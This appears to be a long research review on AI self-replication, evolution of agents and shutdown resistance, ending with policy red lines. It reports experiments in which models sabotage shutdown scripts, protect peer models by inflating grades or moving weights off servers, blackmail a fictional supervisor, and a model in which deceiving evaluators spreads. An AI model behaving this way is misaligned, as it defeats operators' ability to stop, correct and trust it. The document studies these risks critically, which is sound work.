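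They also disagree about how far development has already moved towards an ecosystem. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. He is right about that example, but open-weight models are a harder case, because anyone can modify and share them, and some users will prefer versions that evade filters or keep people hooked. Boudry answers that these users are breeders too, and that many separate owners produced dog breeds in the same way.

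His classification is correct but less reassuring than it sounds, because nobody controls the overall result when thousands of people each keep what they like. Darwin called it "unconscious selection" when breeders change an animal without intending to. Something similar may have begun with AI. For example, OpenAI had meant to retire GPT-4o but brought it back after users who were attached to it protested.

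In July 2026 PNAS published "Domesticated, not feral", a shorter version of Boudry's case, with a reply by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026). *Reply to Boudry* argues that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour and their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. It also cites the weight-copying tests as a sign that the danger is close, but grants that evolution did not produce the behaviour in those tests.

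In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders succeeded for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true, but a breeder who overlooks a dangerous trait has one dangerous dog, while a company may have deployed millions of copies of an AI before it notices the problem. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He and his critics disagree mainly about how soon feral AI might appear and how much damage it could do.

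As for how much damage such systems would do, Boudry expects a long arms race that neither side wins, as with computer viruses. But most computer viruses do not mutate on their own, so that history is weak evidence of how defenders would fare against agents that do evolve. He also observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct, although he concedes that humans wiped out several species of large animals.

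Feral agents might also be badly suited to surviving without their developers. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, explains that domestication can make an organism less able to thrive in the wild, though some domesticated species have still gone feral.

### Where would the variation come from?

Selection can act only on copies that differ. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) describes a lack of variation as the normal condition of AI, since many models are single, monolithic entities that cannot generate it. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways a model might reproduce to see which allow evolution.

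| How the model reproduces | What the new model inherits | Source of variation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies its weight file | The exact weights | None | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Writes out a program that trains a new model | The program | Errors in writing it out | Copying became more accurate, and one lineage mastered a simple game |
| Copies its weights and alters them at random | The altered weights | Random changes | Populations died out, stopped mutating or improved only slightly |
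| Teaches a new model from its own output | The program and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in writing out the program | Copied the program almost perfectly but lost much of the knowledge |

Hintze drew the first result from earlier work, such as the Fudan team's, and from the logic of selection. The second method uses one text in two ways, like von Neumann's tape. A tiny model with about 1.2 million parameters writes out a 1,791-character program. The program runs in a sealed test environment, where it trains a new model to write out the same text. The model generates each character with some randomness, so it sometimes makes a mistake.

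In the first version, 14 or 15 of every 20 copies were exact, and every mutation broke the program. One copy, for example, would have saved the new model under a name that the environment did not recognise. Hintze therefore added 48 lines of settings in which a mistake would alter the new model slightly instead of breaking it. A hundred models with these settings, all poor at copying themselves, then competed, each with the same fixed amount of computation for training itself and producing offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent. A mutation that enlarged the model and another that made it learn faster accounted for the improvement. All three of Lewontin's conditions held, and no person or outside program ranked the models or changed their code.

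Hintze counted offspring that could themselves reproduce, and an earlier run shows why this mattered. In that run, the models that trained fastest became parents more often, so a mutant that barely trained took over. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out one generation later.

Another lineage carried instructions for a simple game in which a player catches small falling blocks and avoids large ones. Its training program introduced random changes only into those instructions, and the model with the best score became the next parent. The lineage went from 47.5 per cent to a perfect score in 107 steps, which took an hour and a quarter on one GPU. Information that did not affect success decayed. After 300 steps, a lineage carrying 100 facts that played no part in selection could answer questions about only 84 of them.

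The third method, random changes to the weights, worked poorly. Most of the changes that had any effect damaged the part of the model that produced the copying program. Average accuracy at the block game rose from 50 per cent to only 57 to 60 per cent. At the highest mutation rate, most of the 100 populations died out. In 12 of the populations, however, a mutation unexpectedly caused the models to write a symbol that turned the command for making mutations into a comment, which computers ignore. These models then made only exact copies and stopped evolving. They outcompeted the others because none of their offspring died of harmful mutations. Hintze concludes that evolution in replicators of this kind may limit itself.

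Hintze tested teaching with a real language model as the parent. It was the smallest in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 0.6 billion parameters, and had been trained on 36 trillion tokens. The child was a new network that started with random weights and learned from text its parent generated. After 2 billion tokens, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. This took about two days on a data-centre GPU, at a rental cost of $100 to $200. Training a hundred children on 10 billion tokens each would take about four and a half years on a good consumer GPU.

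These experiments are strong evidence that copying weights does not by itself lead to evolution, and that very small models can evolve narrow skills with few resources. Hintze warns that somebody could select a small replicator for its ability to exploit a security flaw instead of catch blocks. The smallest model that wrote a working replicator had 27 billion parameters, 45 times as many as the model that Hintze barely had the resources to teach.

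The experiments do not rule out evolution in agents with identical weights, because an agent also has instructions, notes and tools. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists prompts, memories, tools and code among the things an agent could pass on, and rewriting and fine-tuning among the sources of variation. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, later copies did better because earlier ones had left them notes. If some copies wrote better notes than others, and copies with better notes replicated more, a population could evolve without any change to its weights.

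Notes of this kind would pass on what an agent had learned, which animals mostly cannot do through their genes. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, sees the same pattern in today's large language models. Developers retrain the models and keep the improvements, so the models accumulate changes without having offspring, which Rainey calls "persistence without descent". Hintze makes a similar point about the study's one untested method, in which a model copies its weights and then trains the copy further on text that the copy also inherits. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect AI to evolve faster than organisms because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design.

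### AI systems that design their successors

Harris models improvement by design. Humans control fitness by deciding how much computing power each AI gets to run its descendants, while the AIs control variation by designing those descendants. Harris represents the possible programs as a tree that branches at each generation and never returns to an earlier design.

In biology, Fisher's fundamental theorem is that average fitness cannot fall if there is no mutation. It follows from the Price equation when the trait z is fitness itself. The first term then becomes Var(f)/f̄, the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. In the example with 100 systems, this is 0.09/1.1, so average fitness rises from 1.10 to 1.18. Harris shows that this guarantee does not apply to AIs that design their successors, because a parent may design children worse than itself.

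Long-run success depends on how a whole line of descendants performs. Two lines can be compared by multiplying each line's average fitness over successive generations. A line that alternates between 4 and 0.2 copies per system has a simple average of 2.1, but it shrinks by a fifth every two generations (4 × 0.2 = 0.8). A line with a steady 1.1 copies per system grows by about a fifth over the same period (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21).

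Harris does prove that fitness approaches the highest reachable value under two further assumptions, that fitness has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some minimum chance of founding a line of descendants just like itself. Such lines preserve a good design while other lines continue to produce new ones. In Hintze's frozen populations, exact copiers had taken over completely, so no lines remained that could produce a better design.

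Harris's result about deception matters most for the domestication argument. Suppose human evaluators allocate computing power according to how capable each AI seems. An AI with a true capability of 6 that misleads evaluators into adding 2 points scores 8, so it leaves more descendants than an AI with a capability of 7 that misleads nobody. Harris proves that if deception adds to fitness in this way, evolution will increase both capability and deception.

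In this model people control every act of reproduction, but the undesirable trait still spreads. Control over copying is therefore not enough unless the people in charge can also judge what they are copying. Boudry and Friederich had called a related argument close to circular, because an AI that hides selfish motives must already have them. Harris's version requires only that a system's outputs lead evaluators to rate it too highly, whether or not it has motives. Boudry notes that companies retrain models when they discover deception, but this does not correct deception they miss.

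Harris suggests allocating resources by performance on well-defined computational tasks rather than by human judgement. This would remove one source of error, though a system can exploit flaws in an automatic test too. The AIs in the model do not communicate with each other or adapt to what humans do, so the model cannot predict how quickly deception would spread in practice.

### Populations that grow without evolving

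Crawley and Tanaka calculated a population threshold above which a group of collaborating agents multiplies. This growth does not require evolution, because they hold the mix of models and tools constant as the population grows and no variant can increase its share.

The advantage of larger groups comes from modelling an attempt to add agents as a search through possible sequences of actions. Each step multiplies the number of sequences by a factor B, so the work grows exponentially with the depth of the search. But with each extra step, the group solves only a fixed fraction, ρ, of the cases that have failed so far. The benefit of group size, β, equals ρ/ln B.

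Crawley and Tanaka also assume that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. For this to hold, the agents must explore different possibilities and share what they find. If they duplicated each other's efforts or spent much of their time exchanging messages, the advantage of having more agents would shrink. In support of their assumption, Crawley and Tanaka cite tests in which success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of agents, up to 1,024, but the task was reproducing software, not taking over machines.

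Another assumption is that all the agents make one shared attempt at a time, and a success lets each of them add more. This makes luck more important than the equation suggests, because the equation tracks only the average population. Suppose that a success adds two agents for every existing one and that 40 per cent of agents drop out in each period. A success then multiplies the population by 2.6, and a failure multiplies it by 0.6. At the threshold, where one attempt in five succeeds, the average population stays the same size (0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1). But a typical population, with one success and four failures in five attempts, shrinks to about a third of its size (2.6 × 0.6⁴ = 0.34). The average stays constant only because a few lucky populations become very large. A single group just above the threshold would therefore probably die out, but if someone released many groups, a few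 could grow very large.

If the agents also differed in ways that their copies inherited, the more successful variants would become more common and the threshold could fall as the population grew. A defender who only counted agents could not tell this from ordinary growth. Investigators would also need to know which agent came from which and what had changed between them. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record this for prompts, memories, tools and merged models.

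## Is a model that resists shutdown trying to survive?

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to found modern AI, has described a chatbot that faced shutdown in a safety test, and concluded: "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs because nothing else mattered. They then showed it an invented email in which the company announced that it had given up this aim and was shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot might copy itself to a new server. When the magazine asked Hinton whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he answered that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive.

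That answer describes survival as a subgoal, not an instinct. A person pulls a hand out of a fire without working out that burns would interfere with their plans. An agent that treats survival as a subgoal would stop protecting itself as soon as doing so no longer served its other goals.

### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Self-preservation here means behaviour that keeps a system running or unchanged, whatever its cause. In animals, the cause is natural selection. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that animal intelligence comes with instincts to survive and reproduce because it evolved to help animals do both. They argued that AI systems did not go through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They compared intelligence to horns, which help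 an animal win fights but do not make it want to dominate others.

Their premise still holds for the leading models, since developers decide which ones to keep and copy. Training resembles selection in that it strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. But the reward is usually for completing a task, so training is more likely to produce persistence at tasks than a fear of being shut down.

The best reply to Zador and LeCun is that a machine could resist shutdown without a survival drive if staying on helps it do its job. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off unless its designers took precautions, because a robot that is off cannot win games. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point about a robot that fetches coffee. Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in his thesis of instrumental convergence, which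 holds that some aims, such as self-preservation, would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in many situations.

LeCun replied to Russell that the robot has no more reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee. He added that only incompetent designers would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. His first point is correct and researchers can test it, but it is less comforting for goals that are never finished, such as making as much money as possible.

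A third possible cause is imitation. Language models learn from human writing, in which people and fictional computers, such as HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, fight for their lives. A model that reads about its own shutdown may continue the story as it usually goes, by resisting. A fourth possible cause is that the model misreads its instructions or receives conflicting ones. If a user tells a model to solve ten problems and also to accept a shutdown after the third, the model cannot do both.

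These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers change the experiment.

| Cause | If the goal changes | If the wording changes | If the consequences of shutdown change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Resistance continues even with no task left | Little effect | More resistance to permanent deletion than to a pause |
| Means to a goal | Resistance ends when the task is done | Little effect, unless obeying the instruction becomes one of the goals | Less resistance if someone else will finish the task |
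| Imitation | Little effect if the story stays the same | Large effect, especially from dramatic or playful wording | More resistance if shutdown resembles a death, even if the task is unaffected |
| Conflicting instructions | Resistance ends when the task and the shutdown no longer conflict | Resistance ends when the instructions make the priority clear | Little effect once the priority is clear |

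More than one cause can operate at once, and some of their predictions overlap. For example, compliance with shutdown after the task is finished fits both the second and fourth causes.

### How far does the argument from goals reach?

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave instrumental convergence a mathematical form. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that can move to a room on the left, move to a room on the right, or enter a shutdown state. Once it shuts down, it can't leave that state. If the agent must end up in one of the three states and each state has a random value, shutdown will be best a third of the time and one of the rooms will be best the other two thirds. With 99 rooms instead of two, staying on is better 99 times in 100.

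The result depends on assigning the values at random, which is not how developers choose goals. Turner and colleagues also suggested that agents that avoid shutdown would then accumulate resources, but gave little argument for that step.

Thorstad's philosophical critique, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), finds two further gaps in the argument. First, an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, so staying on can help with one and harm another. Second, anyone who uses the argument to predict a catastrophe has to show that agents would resist shutdown even when their actions were about to cause one, even though it would also ruin most of the goals they might have.

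The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved a more general result. Under his assumptions, an agent that prefers what will happen if it stays on will reliably try to prevent shutdown, and an agent with the opposite preference will try to cause it. Thorstad replies with the example of a dog that finds something disgusting on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when its owner asks. An agent could similarly prefer to keep working unless somebody asks it to stop. The example shows that such an agent is possible, but experiments are needed to find out whether training produces one.

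### Palisade's shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research gave OpenAI's models and several others a series of simple maths problems, and partway through notified each model that its computer would shut down. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs, typically by altering or disabling the shutdown script. When Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down", three OpenAI models still sabotaged the script in some runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction, and three other models never resisted with or without it.

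Critics said the instructions conflicted, because a model that allowed the shutdown could not finish the problems. The Palisade team then tried four clearer versions. Resistance fell but did not disappear. One model, codex-mini, prevented the shutdown in 47 per cent of tests even though its instructions were to allow shutdown with the task unfinished.

Schlatter and colleagues also looked for a survival motive by warning the models that the computer held their only copy and that after a shutdown "you will never run again". Every model resisted more. Selection and imitation would both produce this result, and so would concern for the task if the model expects to resume it later. The researchers thought the models had probably recognised the warning as fiction, and they did not claim to know why resistance increased.

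One reader of the post by Schlatter and colleagues suspected that the sabotage was a habit left over from training, in which an automatic grader rewards reasoning models for correct answers. The reader rewrote the prompt as a scoring scheme that gave points for solving the problems but, after a shutdown notice, only for letting the shutdown happen. Sabotage fell to one run in 400, and rose only to four in 400 when the reader added a warning much like Palisade's. The reader had adjusted the prompt by trial and error on two of the models, so their results are weaker evidence, but o3, which was not one of them, never sabotaged the shutdown in its 200 runs.

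### Google DeepMind's reanalysis

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda rebuilt the experiment and read the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted. According to Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, whenever the model failed to comply after an advance warning, it had written that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then changed one feature of the experiment at a time and ran each version 1,000 times.

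| Version | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice during the task, no advance warning | 7 per cent |
| Advance warning that a notice may come and that the model must comply | 84 per cent |
| Clear statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100 per cent |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100 per cent |
| Original wording, but shutdown comes after the task | 100 per cent |

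The 7 per cent figure makes the models look more resistant than they were, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which would trigger the shutdown. A model that first tried to hand in its answers failed. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage. Some models failed because they stopped acting altogether, apparently to accept the shutdown, so the clearer instructions also told them to keep requesting problems.

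The last two rows are hard to reconcile with a survival instinct. Deletion and replacement should provoke such an instinct if anything does, and it should not disappear when the maths is finished. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent, though only for this wording and this task. Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well in the same setting, so a developer cannot assume that an instruction that seems clear will be clear enough.

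One reader thought that Google DeepMind's reanalysis had explained too much away. The reader argued that a model might recognise that staying on would serve its task, but give more weight to an explicit order. Clear wording would then suppress the behaviour without removing the reasoning behind it, and nobody can write an order against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers behind the reanalysis distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the present task, from a general tendency towards self-preservation instilled by training. The researcher said that the narrow kind, together with instruction following, was enough to explain the results. The reader replied that the narrow kind had been the worry all along, because a more capable system would notice how many other tasks also require it to stay on.

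The results are strong evidence against a survival instinct in these three models, but they barely weaken Omohundro's argument, which doesn't depend on one. A member of the Palisade team later agreed with Nanda that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to complete the task.

Palisade's later study of 13 models had similar results. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over any other instruction. Thorstad concludes that the problem lay largely with one model.

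### A "survival instinct" in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct*, used biological language much more extensively. They had language models control agents on a grid in a simulation based on Sugarscape, which dates from 1996. Each agent spends energy to move, gains it by finding food, and dies when it runs out. It can also share energy, reproduce, or kill another agent to take its energy. The prompt describes these rules but does not tell the agent to survive.

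In the harshest test, two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 per cent of trials and two Gemini models in 50 per cent. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83.3 per cent of trials. Masumori and Ikegami call these results "the first empirical evidence for genuine survival instincts in LLM agents".

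Masumori and Ikegami also added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", and GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7 per cent. They took this to mean that GPT-4o had been acting on a real instinct before, rather than playing a game. But the rules, the energy levels and the consequences of running out of energy were the same in both versions. If GPT-4o was imitating, we would expect a small change in wording to change its behaviour a lot. The two researchers do not give the number of trials, but nearly all their percentages are multiples of one sixth. If there were six trials of each version, attacks fell from five to one, and a gap at least that wide would occur by chance about one time in 12.

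A second experiment told agents to collect treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, seven of the eight models always complied. When deadly poison lay in the way, four models complied only a third of the time. Masumori and Ikegami describe this as self-preservation overriding the task, but an agent that dies on the way will not collect the treasure either. An obstacle that ended the mission without killing the agent would have been a useful control. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are among the larger models, went into the poison every time, so the tendency to avoid it did not increase with model size.

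The claim that agents reproduced "spontaneously" also needs a comparison with agents that act at random. At every step, the prompt listed six actions: reproduce, stay put, or move in one of four directions. An agent choosing at random would often have reproduced once it had enough energy. Masumori and Ikegami compared the agents' movements with a random walk but reported no such comparison for reproduction.

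Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to the survival-minded reasoning common in human writing. This explanation is plausible, but it describes imitation, so "instinct" is a misleading name for the behaviour. A person who isn't hungry can still know from adventure stories what a starving castaway might do.

### What newer models do

More recent tests use ordinary work instead of survival scenarios, and resistance is much rarer in them. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six differently worded requests at ten points in each, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine. The agents failed to comply 0.8 per cent of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks,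 and 1.4 per cent in recorded sessions with real developers. The highest rate for any model was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks.

Most of the disobedient responses in the two sets of benchmark tasks contained the next command for the task, with no attempt to refuse or postpone the shutdown. When responses included a reason, it was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a shutdown request that mentioned its budget as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Such statements may not reveal the real cause, so a comparison between two of the requests is more informative. In the developer sessions, models disobeyed a plain order to stop 2.7 per cent of the time, the highest rate for any of the six requests. The rate was 0.3 per cent when they were told that the task had been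 cancelled and nobody would use the results. Neither message threatened to terminate the agent, and models disobeyed the requests that did less often than they disobeyed the plain order. This pattern fits a concern with unfinished work much better than a concern with survival.

Agents also disobeyed more often when they could not verify who had sent the request. In a separate run without signatures, non-compliance on the command-line tasks rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from zero to 23 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5. But ignoring an unsigned request can be right. Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that the agents had to read, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, while Fable 5 obeyed one. A test that counted only refusals would have rated Gemini the safer model, although anyone able to add a sentence to a file could have stopped it. Agents also disobeyed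 signed requests. In the developer sessions, about 61 per cent of the disobedient responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) varied the possible causes separately. They gave ten models seven office-style jobs, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules. In one job, an agent has to finish its analyses before its machine goes out of service, and the shortcut is to tamper with the shutdown controls. Other shortcuts have nothing to do with survival, such as taking computing credits from another team. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. When the official procedure could not work, the rate was 15.7 percentage points above the baseline. Neither stressing that success was critical nor adding an existential threat had a comparable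 effect. The argument from goals predicts this pattern, since it expects models to take shortcuts more often when they are useful for the task.

The behaviour varies between models, and two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of those 86 cases. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether a better system should replace an existing one, first with the model as the existing system and then as the proposed replacement. Given identical performance figures, most models argued against replacement when they were the existing system and for it when they were the replacement. Some of the more capable models were inconsistent in this way 40 to 50 per cent of the time, but one Claude Sonnet model was inconsistent only 3.5 per cent of the time. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) concludes from such gaps between companies' models that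 the behaviour comes from particular training choices and is not inherent in language models.

### Models that protect other models

In 2026 Yujin Potter and colleagues at two campuses of the University of California tested whether models would protect other models. In one task, an agent grades a second agent whose poor results should lead to its shutdown. In another, the first agent moves files off a server that is about to close, under rules that require it to leave the second agent's weights behind. Some agents inflated grades, disabled the shutdown setting or moved the weights off the server, and they did so more often when their records described the other agent as a good collaborator.

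Conflicting instructions explain this less easily. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompts stopped stressing the goal's importance. Dawn Song, one of Potter's co-authors, told the magazine that her team's prompts contained no such language. Protecting another model also doesn't help the agent complete its own task. According to Fortune, the researchers suggested that the models may be reproducing patterns in human data, but also raised the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity".

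*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested whether models protect each other out of solidarity by replacing the second agent with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, protection did not differ significantly between the human and the AI. This is strong evidence against loyalty to their own kind, and it is consistent with models having learned from human writing to be kind to good colleagues. The replication confirmed the direction of most of the original results but not their size, and Potter's team also got different figures when it retested one of the Gemini models. Within one family of models, the smaller ones protected others more, which does not fit the expectation that such behaviour grows with intelligence.

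The presence of another agent can also change how a model responds to its own shutdown. In *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, mentioning a peer raised self-preservation from 1 to 43 per cent for GPT-4o and from 2 to 83 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. A fixed instinct should not depend so heavily on whether a peer is mentioned.

### What would justify the word "instinct"?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming", in which a system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, with an episode in ape language research. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee named Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many researchers thought apes were close to mastering language.

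The psychologist Herbert Terrace ended the excitement. He had hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. But when he recorded every session and counted the signs, he found that trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs asking repeatedly for an orange. Terrace thought chimpanzees had learned to keep signing until they got a treat.

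Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in AI research: reliance on striking anecdotes, few control conditions, vague theories and language that assumes models have beliefs and desires. They cite a well-known test in which Claude, facing replacement, blackmailed a fictional supervisor over an affair. Its designers acknowledged that the scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the goal. Summerfield and colleagues compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster is little evidence of how the actor behaves at home. The comparison is less reassuring for an agent with access to real email, because it can send the threat whether or not it is playing a part.

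Several controls would help to show whether a model has anything like a survival instinct:

- **A harmless version of the same conflict.** Summerfield and colleagues imagine a model that has to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavers just as much over desserts as over shutdown, the experiment has measured its response to conflicting instructions.
- **No unfinished task.** An instinct should persist when there is nothing left to do. In Google DeepMind's version of this test, it did not.
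- **Somebody else in danger.** If a model protects a human colleague or an unrelated program as readily as itself, "self-preservation" is the wrong description.
- **Many wordings of the same facts.** Resistance that disappears when the prompt mentions a game depends on the story.
- **A baseline for chance.** Researchers need to know how often a random or confused agent would do the same thing.

Researchers would have good reason to use the word "instinct" if a model still resisted after all of these, and resisted permanent deletion more than a pause. No published result shows nearly this much. The results don't rule out such a disposition either, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Gemini's written reasoning in the Google DeepMind experiment often suggested that the shutdown notice was a trick. Biyani and colleagues reduced this problem by using real developers'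 sessions, which outside judges found much harder to recognise as tests. Non-compliance was still low.

Summerfield and colleagues concede that AI models, unlike apes, improve every few months, and that waiting to run every control experiment could delay an urgent warning. A sensible compromise is to publish alarming behaviour early but report only what the model did. "The model disabled the script in 79 of 100 runs" is as urgent as "the model wanted to live", and it remains true whatever researchers later learn about the cause.

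### Why the cause matters, and when it does not

Each cause calls for a different remedy. If selection were producing agents that evade deletion, clearer prompts would achieve little, and people would have to regain control of which agents get copied. If an agent resists because staying on helps it reach a goal, developers can change what they reward in training, or let the agent save its work so that it loses less by stopping. If it is imitating its training text, they can change that text or the character they train the model to adopt. Conflicting instructions are the cheapest cause to fix, with an explicit order of priority and signed stop requests. A developer who mistakes them for a survival instinct may spend money on retraining when adding a sentence to the instructions would have been enough. Thorstad warns that the technical methods for making agents accept shutdown reduce their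 performance, so it helps to know how much agents resist, and why, before using these methods.

The opposite mistake, assuming that a model without a survival instinct is harmless, is more dangerous. Rajamanoharan and Nanda treat the behaviour they studied as a risk of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, but accidents can be serious. An agent that disables a shutdown script because it misread its instructions leaves the operator with a running machine, just as an agent with a survival instinct would. If it is moving money or attacking a network at the time, the damage is the same. A model that is only imitating fugitives from stories can also act competently, since it may have learned from technical manuals how to copy files.

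Keeping the shutdown control where the model can't change it helps in all four cases. In Palisade's experiments, the shutdown script was on the computer where the model was working, and the model could edit it. An operator who can cut the power, cancel the agent's passwords or stop the model through the company that runs it doesn't need the agent's cooperation, at least until the agent has copied itself somewhere else.

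## How has self-replication become a line in AI policy?

An operator can switch off an AI agent only while it runs on machines the operator controls. Scientists worried about losing that control have asked governments to treat self-replication as a red line, a limit that no AI system may cross. Legislators rarely took this approach to computer viruses in the 1980s and 1990s, and mostly prohibited damage and unauthorised access. A ban on copying prohibits a mechanism rather than the harm it may cause, so its scope depends heavily on how it defines copying and permission.

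### From Beijing to Seoul

In October 2023 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a group of Chinese and Western scientists, recommended that governments define red lines. Under the proposal, an AI system that crossed a line would be shut down immediately, "including all copies" (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

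The group met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first would bar any AI system from being able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". It covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability. The other four concern power-seeking, weapons, cyberattacks and deception. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao among the signatories. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

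The word "able" makes this a rule about capability, so a model that could copy itself would break it even if it never did so. The rule also requires both "approval and assistance", so an agent that copies itself on request but without help breaks it too. On a literal reading, the agents in the Fudan tests crossed the line even though researchers had told them to replicate. The signatories wanted developers to prove that their systems would not cross any of the lines. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* specified that developers should demonstrate this to their national authorities.

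Two months after Beijing, ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted weaker language. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognises that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", and gives autonomous replication and adaptation "without explicit human approval or permission" as one example. It does not prohibit replication, and it drops Beijing's requirement for human assistance, so an agent that copies itself unaided with its owner's permission is acceptable.

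The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the Seoul summit as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, but that summit ended without agreed thresholds. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) noted that China had sent representatives to the ministerial meetings in Seoul but did not join the agreement.

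Later proposals shortened the wording further. The World Economic Forum (2025) gave "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of behaviour that should be off limits, alongside breaking into computer systems. The *Global call for AI red lines*, an open letter asking governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026, mentions autonomous replication only as a possible red line. None of these texts explains who must authorise a copy, or whether one authorisation can cover many copies.

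### European and Chinese rules

Recital 110 of the EU's 2024 AI Act lists risks identified in international discussions, including models making copies of themselves, or "self-replicating", and training other models. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. Article 55 requires companies whose models pose "systemic risk" to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

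Companies that sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models agree to assess four risks for every such model. One is loss of control, which the code links to self-replication, among other causes. They must also consider whether a model can self-replicate. If a model exfiltrates its own weights in a serious security breach, they have five days to report it. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a convenient way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act.

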